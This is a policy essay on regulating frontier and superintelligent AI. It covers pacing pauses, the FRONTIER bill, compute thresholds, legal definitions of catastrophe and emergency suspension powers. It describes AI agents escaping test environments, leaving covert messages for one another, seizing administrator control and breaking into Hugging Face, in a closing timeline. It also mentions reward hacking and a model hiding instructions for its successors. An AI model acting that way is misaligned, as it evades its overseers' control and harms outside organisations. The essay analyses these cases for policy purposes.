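As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Its safety and security staff may use the model during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

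Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separated us from an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would add up to only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Both figures are based on the assumption that all progress stops during each wait, while Lifland's estimate of about two months for the legal version is not.

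The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days reflects competition. The leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited three months on its own could lose its place. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reflects a similar concern. Rodriguez notes that it allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of its rivals. A law that bound every American developer would at least remove domestic competition as an excuse.

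Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he points out that the only federal bill the company had promoted was a much weaker one it had drafted itself.

### Time and honest information

Critics of the gradual approach object that every step takes time and depends on honest information, and that regulators may have neither. FRONTIER's deadlines show how long the steps could take. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the rules for IVOs would be due at the end of August. If the first licence followed three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive until May 2029. Yet according to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself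 without human involvement as soon as 2027.

That forecast may be wrong, but AI has already begun to speed up AI research. The independent evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a trial in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar period of five to seven days. Results on one problem don't show how soon AI could do all of the research, but they make a two-year wait for the first IVO report look risky.

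Supporters of gradual regulation reply that this is a reason to start sooner and to create ways of buying time. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Even a short delay can be useful. While Anthropic held back the training of its next model, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

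Congress could also shorten FRONTIER's deadlines, or tie each new restriction to what models can do instead of to a date. Under Amodei's capability thresholds, a restriction would apply as soon as a model crossed the relevant threshold, even if that happened earlier than expected.

Getting honest information is harder. Embedded evaluators are a good way to deal with a company that hides what it knows, provided they can see everything. Mowshowitz finds that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A legal duty to provide access could help. FRONTIER would allow only narrow restrictions on an IVO's access, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limits in its report.

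But an evaluator who sees everything the company sees may still miss what the company doesn't know. Even if OpenAI had been completely candid, Astra's testers would not have known whether the model was safe. The best response under gradual regulation is to treat such uncertainty as a reason to hold a model back. Amodei's thresholds could do this if developers had to prove that their safety measures had kept up. FRONTIER's emergency power couldn't be used this way, because the government would first have to find that a catastrophe was imminent.

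## The case that too little regulation is the smaller danger

Supporters of gradual regulation say that an official who cannot tell whether a model is safe should hold it back, while their opponents say that such an official should not have the power to decide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei partly concedes the opponents' point, acknowledging that regulators often lack the information they need, so their rules can be burdensome without doing much good. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

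Two quite different groups doubt that the benefits of laws aimed at superintelligence outweigh the drawbacks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He thinks government approval of models would protect the leading companies and slow the country down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations set. They want more effort put into helping society withstand AI's harms.

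### Sacks's objections

In May 2025 Sacks said that loss of control was a legitimate worry, but that people had hyped it far beyond the evidence. Since then he has mostly attacked the proposed remedies. In August 2026 he said that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he argued that regulators of aircraft and medicines take years to approve a product, and that China would win while American developers waited.

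Sacks is right about medicines. Amodei himself says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. But FRONTIER would not require approval before release, and Amodei's waiting period would restrict a model's use in AI research, not its sale. His plan for mandatory testing is closer to what Sacks fears, because a shortage of testers could create a queue. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He still considers that enough time for reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

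Sacks also expects the rules to protect the companies that ask for them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's five principles "regulatory capture" because big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models could not. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue on it, and a company with $40 million would spend half. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

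The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Under FRONTIER, the smaller company in the example would not need an auditor.

Thresholds don't fully remove the problem, because a growing company would eventually cross them. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A similar shortage of licensed assessors could stop an AI company almost as effectively as a ban. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check for such shortages every year. Exempting small models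 also creates a safety risk, because people can download some of them and customise them until few safeguards remain.

On 13 September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, Sacks published a post telling them to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they also had commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to huge lawsuits. He admitted that he could not see their unreleased models, and said he would support a slowdown if those models were frightening enough.

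This position was more cautious than his complaint about hype. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so developers had already lost control of systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The break-in is the kind of evidence that Sacks found missing in 2025, though it does not prove that a superintelligence would destroy humanity.

His case for a voluntary slowdown weakened during the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped in September, Google could have overtaken them, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds every company. Outsiders also cannot check a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source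 for the planned date of its next training run and for the delay.

In November Sacks added a political objection, predicting that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and that its officials would use this power to suppress "disinformation" and dissent. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained in Freedom Bunker that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. But Amodei's June essay proposes that the government could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, and that the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

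The federal government has already acted without such limits. On 12 June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. Sacks defended the administration the next day. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for such a ban and let companies appeal to a court might leave officials less room for abuse than they have now.

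### Trump's "hoax" and his guardrails

Trump shares Sacks's concern about China but has been less consistent about the danger. Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that in Ireland on 13 September he said "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. The next day he dismissed an AI takeover as a "hoax". He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called the opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

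On the weekend after Democrats won the midterms, Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that he was ready to work with Democrats on them. But he opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, it was unclear how much regulation he would accept.

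A person can consistently believe that AI will never take over the world and want rules against hacking. The November remark is harder to reconcile with the claim that a clever president is the only safeguard AI needs. But Trump had mentioned guardrails before he made that claim, so he did not simply reverse himself. He may have changed his emphasis because he now has to bargain with a Democratic Congress, and he has not named a rule he would sign.

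### Baptists and bootleggers

In September Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Parts of the United States banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootleggers could hardly defend their profits in public, but the Baptists made a sincere case for the same law.

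In *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, Malone tells a similar story about the American meat inspection law of 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had turned the public against Chicago's meatpackers. The largest packers already supported federal inspection, because it helped them sell to Europe, and they got Congress to keep taxpayers paying for it. The law then imposed federal requirements on their smaller competitors.

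In the AI version of this argument, the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the bootleggers. Townhall adds that two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. The companies could profit from a shared limit on how fast they develop AI, since none would have to fear a rival racing ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would also stifle new competitors.

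But the leading companies are asking for some rules that could hurt them badly. Amodei's five principles would let the government block even Anthropic's models. On the day he published them, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards work before each new step. A strict regulator could use either proposal to stop the products these companies depend on.

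A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass, so a voluntary sacrifice would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic did delay a training run, but its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning this made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain much of the rise. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

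Yandle's account can explain why a rule passes, but not whether the rule is good. Federal inspection could both make meat safer and enrich the big packers. The account also explains little about the campaign for a ban, which would forbid what the leading companies are trying to build.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument does not depend on anyone's motives. In November 2026 they announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and explained its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that stand between a new capability and its effects.

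Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only AI's power seriously, and expect a superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously, and try to protect existing professions and procedures from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and ask how to ease the bottlenecks. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make drug testing faster.

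Narayanan and Kapoor developed this outlook in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their *At a glance* lists one essay arguing that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, and another comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If these arguments are right, a law that certifies models one by one, or adds duties when a model crosses a threshold, would miss much of the danger.

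They therefore want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central. They call it the most neglected defence. A hospital, for instance, can patch its software and keep backups whichever model an attacker uses. Resilience matters more if highly capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

Resilience and regulation can work together. Suppose criminals would otherwise carry out 100 serious cyberattacks in a year. A law that prevented half of them by keeping capable models from criminals would leave 50. Defences that stopped 80 percent would alone leave 20, and both measures together would leave 10. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines duties for developers with investment in resilience to biological and cyber attacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Regulation and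 resilience would conflict only if they competed for the same money or political attention.

Kapoor and colleagues differ from Sacks on most other points. Sacks and Trump describe AI as a race that one country will win. If organisations set the pace, a lead of a few months matters less than how well a country uses its models, and a short delay would do less damage than Sacks fears. Sacks would rely largely on markets and lawsuits, while Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

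The evidence of 2026 on automated AI research is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended work. When they tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Yet Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Both findings can be true because code is comparatively easy to check. The dispute is over how much of AI research companies can reduce to problems with a measurable score. If they can do this for most of it, recursive self-improvement could advance far before any agent writes a publishable paper.

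The agent incidents are harder to reconcile with this view. A hospital has to buy a new system, train its staff and change its procedures before patients benefit, but OpenAI's agents did not need anyone at Hugging Face to adopt them. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slow institutions would not delay such an attack, and might make it worse by taking months to patch their systems.

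The incidents weaken the claim that organisations determine how quickly AI has effects, but they support the call for resilience because better defences could limit the damage. Advocates of a ban would answer that no defence designed by people could stop a system smarter than they are.

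## Whether legal definitions reach the dangerous systems

Any law on superintelligence, whether a total ban or a yearly audit, has to define which systems it covers. Legislators cannot measure danger directly, so they regulate something measurable that usually goes with it, such as the size of a training run. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this substitute a proxy. It uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for cases where a rule fails because its proxy doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

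In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it for points because points were easier to count. The agent scored more by driving in circles and repeatedly collecting the same bonuses than by finishing the race.

A legal definition that stands in for a danger can cover too much or too little. If a park bans vehicles to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule keeps out electric cars, which emit none, and lets in a diesel generator. New technology makes such mistakes more likely. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it did not legally count as being in orbit. The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

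The personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act obsolete because one of the act's definitions left out any recording stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the act did not apply because the player copied its music from a computer. Heavier penalties would not have made the act or the treaty effective.

### Compute thresholds

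Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the European threshold of 10^25 but a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26.

Both thresholds weaken as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. By then the American laws would no longer cover a new model of that ability, and about five weeks later such a model would fall below the European threshold too.

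Tripling is a reasonable assumption. LawAI reports that the cost of training a simple image-recognition model to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four, so better methods would account for the other factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. At that rate, the figure after two years would be 1.4 × 10^25. These numbers are old and come from a small model, and methods for frontier models may improve faster or slower. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found in November, the thresholds may be becoming outdated faster than they used to.

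A fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models, because falling prices let more companies pass it. The United States had this problem with its export controls on supercomputers, which in 1991 covered any machine that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. Officials had to raise the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006.

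A compute threshold should rise as ordinary models grow if legislators want to watch only the few most advanced models of the day. If they want to cover every model that could kill large numbers of people, the threshold should fall, because reaching a given dangerous ability takes less computation each year.

Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill requires the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But officials could only raise the threshold, even in the review due every two years. If a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train turned out to be able to help design a pandemic virus, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a detailed reading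 of the bill, recommends letting officials lower the threshold.

Other American legislation gives officials even less freedom to change what the law covers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from a state agency, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 federal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it. The European Commission can change its definition without a new statute. It can also designate smaller models, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies as another difference from the American bills.

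Crude proxies have advantages, however. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an order to drive safely. Belfield defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. A law based on abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when somebody might already have stolen it. They know the size of a training run beforehand. A frontier run also needs a huge data centre and chips from a handful of suppliers, so a government can check what developers report. Few companies can afford such a run, so the law doesn't burden everyone else.

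This defence depends on progress continuing to come mainly from more computation. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Recursive self-improvement could cause this, since an AI that redesigned its own training might gain more from better methods than from more chips. But the first superintelligence would probably still come from an enormous training run, because the leading companies tend to use all the chips they can get. The threshold is more likely to miss a later superintelligence that a less careful company builds cheaply.

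### Biological models

The EU's rules classify models by what they generate as well as by size. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, points out that this seems to exclude models trained mainly on biological data. ESM3-large took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the minimum, but it generates protein sequences rather than human language. The strictest duties also don't apply to ESM3-large, because they cover only models with "systemic risk", and only a general-purpose model can legally have that status.

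Hopkins worries more about ESM3-large's successors than about the model itself. A chatbot might help more people attempt a biological attack, while a future biological model might show them how to make the 1918 influenza virus deadlier and more contagious. A person or a more general AI could use such a model as a tool, even though it would not be a superintelligence.

The Commission's AI Office could close the gap by announcing that protein sequences count as language, or by using the guidelines' clause on models that "exceptionally" show significant generality. Neither step alone would impose the strictest duties on ESM3-large, because its training used only a tenth of the computation that creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would still have to designate it individually.

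American definitions miss such models by a wider margin. ESM3-large used 1 percent of the computation needed to qualify as a frontier model, and FRONTIER also requires a broad training set and general output. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, had a simpler solution. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as LawAI describes.

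### What counts as a catastrophe

FRONTIER's strongest provisions depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". Its definition closely resembles California's, and each part of it leaves something out.

Under the bill, the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Researchers have warned about loss of control for years, so a court could hardly call it unforeseeable in general. A developer might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular way it came about, such as a model hiding instructions for its successors in their training data, because nothing like that had happened before. The bill does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. If experts put the chance that a model would kill everyone at 1 in 100,000, its developer could call that risk immaterial, although the expected loss would be 80,000 lives.

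The deaths, injuries or damage must arise from "a single incident". A sudden takeover that killed millions would qualify, but a gradual loss of control might not. Suppose a company lets a model run its computer security, then its data centres, then the design of its next model, and after two years no employee can overrule it. Nobody has died, nothing has broken, and no single day stands out as the incident. The bill does not define "incident", so the government's lawyers could argue that the whole process was one. They could also argue that it will end in one. The company's lawyers could reply that every step was routine. The rule could also exclude repeated accidents. Ten separate accidents that each killed 40 people would kill 400 in total, but none would exceed the threshold of 50.

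The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct, and persuasion is not among them. A model that gained power by giving officials convincing advice would fall under the definition only if it had also evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a risk of mass death, so officials do not have to wait for the deaths. The commerce secretary may issue an emergency order only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this could include a model likely to cause a disaster years from now, because the risk already exists. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", though the drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

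They could also define "loss of control", which developers would have to report even if it harmed nobody. The Canary Institute thinks the term includes any escape from a test environment, but wants the bill to make this explicit.

The EU's definition of systemic risk suits gradual dangers better. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident, and it includes serious effects on society. The American bill from 2025 is also broad, covering loss of control, "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties. But a company can more easily predict what will kill 50 people than what will seriously affect society, so it would have more room to dispute a fine under the broader wording.

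### Models that have never left the company

The EU may not be able to apply its broad definition of harm to a model before release, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Last summer's escapes happened during tests. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI's own report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that the company used only internally.

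OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers quickly questioned the office's authority. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Scannell also thought it was a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

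A Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes both sides, reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The Commission asked the companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's report of 4 December on the planned investigations.

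The official's answer could work for an agent that breaks into a few companies and then stops. With a superintelligence, the Act would become enforceable only after people had begun to lose control. It would not apply to a model that stayed in its data centre and secretly altered its successors. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested a more useful argument, that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. That failure comes before any escape, so a regulator could in principle act earlier, but the Act exempts that research.

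There are other ways to argue that the Act covers unreleased models:

- The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and that the duties apply from then on, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. A company that intends to sell a model would then have duties while training it.
- A model for purely internal use is generally outside the Act, but Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* notes an exception if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A research model that designs the next version of a chatbot might be essential to that chatbot.
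- The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The agents did attack real systems, though their developers had not meant to test them there.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act under which it would cover internal models, and the objections to them. Whether the Act covers these models matters beyond last summer's incidents, because recursive self-improvement would consist of autonomous AI research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts such research among the most consequential things a company can do with an internal model.

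American laws and bills address internal use more directly. California already requires large developers to manage and report on the risks of using their models internally. The FRONTIER bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Its safety framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The bill mentions internal use so often that a court would probably apply it to models still in training. A developer might argue otherwise, because a frontier model must be "made available or used" in commerce and a model still in training is neither.

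Companies with little revenue could escape FRONTIER's requirements more easily, because it leaves them in its lowest tier. They must publish a report on a model only when they offer it to outsiders, and only large developers must report on internal use. Such a company could train a superintelligence for its own use and have nothing to report until something went wrong.

### Defining a ban

Some advocates want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernández (2025), a lawyer, argues that a ban fails if it defines the forbidden systems by a result, such as AI that could cause human extinction. Under this kind of law, nobody could prove that a system was covered until it had killed everyone, and no court would be left to enforce the ban.

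The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence mainly by ability, which is an improvement. But officials could not confirm that a model outperformed people at most tasks until someone had built it, which the ban is meant to prevent.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) had earlier asked whether a vague definition would really be fatal, since the law uses vague terms all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison keeps most people well away from the line. A ban on AGI, Hernández argues, would more likely rely on fines, as the EU's Act does. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while doing most of what legislators wanted to prevent.

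The Sanders and Casar bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years, but severe penalties can make a vague law harder to use. Prosecutors once used the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization", against people who had only broken a website's terms of service. Courts responded by narrowing the law, according to LawAI. They might do the same to a criminal ban if engineers could not tell in advance what it prohibited.

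A narrow reading would encourage designs that comply only in form. A developer could split one system into five specialised models that work together, none of which matches people at most tasks. It could also leave out a few abilities and add them after the inspection. According to its official summary, the bill addresses the second tactic by covering systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level, but there would still be room to dispute what counts as easy.

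Hernández recommends copying nuclear agreements, which rely on measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The law would forbid AI systems with specific abilities that make a catastrophe possible, perhaps copying themselves, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. The Sanders and Casar bill takes the same approach with its "precursor characteristics". Unlike plutonium, a model might behave differently when an inspector measures it. A limit on computation avoids that problem, but Hernández expects company lawyers to look for ways around it. A ban would probably need both kinds of limit, so that a model that evaded one might still violate the other.

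### Spending tests and faster repairs

Legislators can also base definitions on what a company spends. FRONTIER's upper tiers take account of a developer's spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation, regardless of how its accounts classify that spending. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, looked only at revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft applied a revenue threshold even to its basic category of frontier developer. The Canary Institute called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion that a revenue test could miss.

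FRONTIER closes part of the loophole by giving every frontier developer some duties. Congress could close the rest by placing a company in the upper tiers if it meets either financial test, rather than requiring both. A laboratory that spent billions would then have the heavier duties whether or not it sold anything.

A spending test applies to the whole company, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping each training run just below a limit. But it becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year and the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of reaching a given ability falls 18-fold in two years, from $1 billion to about $56 million, while the number of operations needed falls only ninefold. A spending test therefore helps to identify the leading companies, but not the ones that copy them cheaply.

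LawAI mainly advises lawmakers to write a rule's purpose into the law, so that courts can interpret the proxy according to that purpose, and to update the proxy quickly. American officials have shown that they can update one quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fit the limits. A year later the department banned the redesigned chips as well, and the new rule took effect within a week of its announcement.

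Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises FRONTIER for being similarly flexible, because it leaves technical standards to the licensed verification organisations. These organisations could update how they assess a model, but they could not extend the law to a company outside the top tier. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which comes closer to solving that problem, but officials would first have to know that a model existed and have some idea of what it could do.

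## Whether government could stop a dangerous model in time

A law can cover the right models and still fail if nobody stops a dangerous one in time. California, New York and Illinois give their officials no power to suspend a model, and the European Commission may lack power over models that a company is still testing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed American plan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

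### From a warning to an emergency order

The secretary could act on any information, including a developer's own incident report, but only an independent verification organization (IVO) would have a duty to refer a case. If it concludes that a developer's precautions fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the secretary. The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, then sets out this procedure:

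1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary can skip both if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, must hold it and decide within 30 days. The secretary has to share the evidence and show that it is adequate.
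3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

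An order would normally also apply to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience could bring ten years in prison.

On paper, a secretary who received a referral in the morning could issue a provisional order that afternoon, without a technical assessment. The procedure is more likely to fail before anyone makes a referral than after.

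Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. A smaller laboratory would have at most a yearly auditor, who would have no duty to warn the secretary. Its incident reports would go to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to review them but would have no deadline. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but the bill would not give that agency the power to suspend the model.

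Even a proper referral might achieve nothing, because the secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. The bill sets no deadline for answering a referral and does not require the secretary to explain a refusal. Congress would hear of every order within three days, but it might never learn about warnings that didn't lead to an order. State attorneys general could sign up to receive referrals, so a refusal might leak out, but they could not issue an order themselves.

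As Rep. Trahan's office explains, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could dismiss a secretary for refusing to act, but could not use other means either. If the president agreed with the refusal, no other department could use its own powers on those grounds.

The secretary could also lose the power by acting too slowly. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the provisional order lapsed before the final order was ready, the developer could switch the model back on, and the secretary could not order it off again without materially different evidence.

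### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI later reconstructed most of the timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for 16 July.

| Date | Event |
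|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator-level control of the shared system, and take it offline |
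| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents that are taking over part of its research network |
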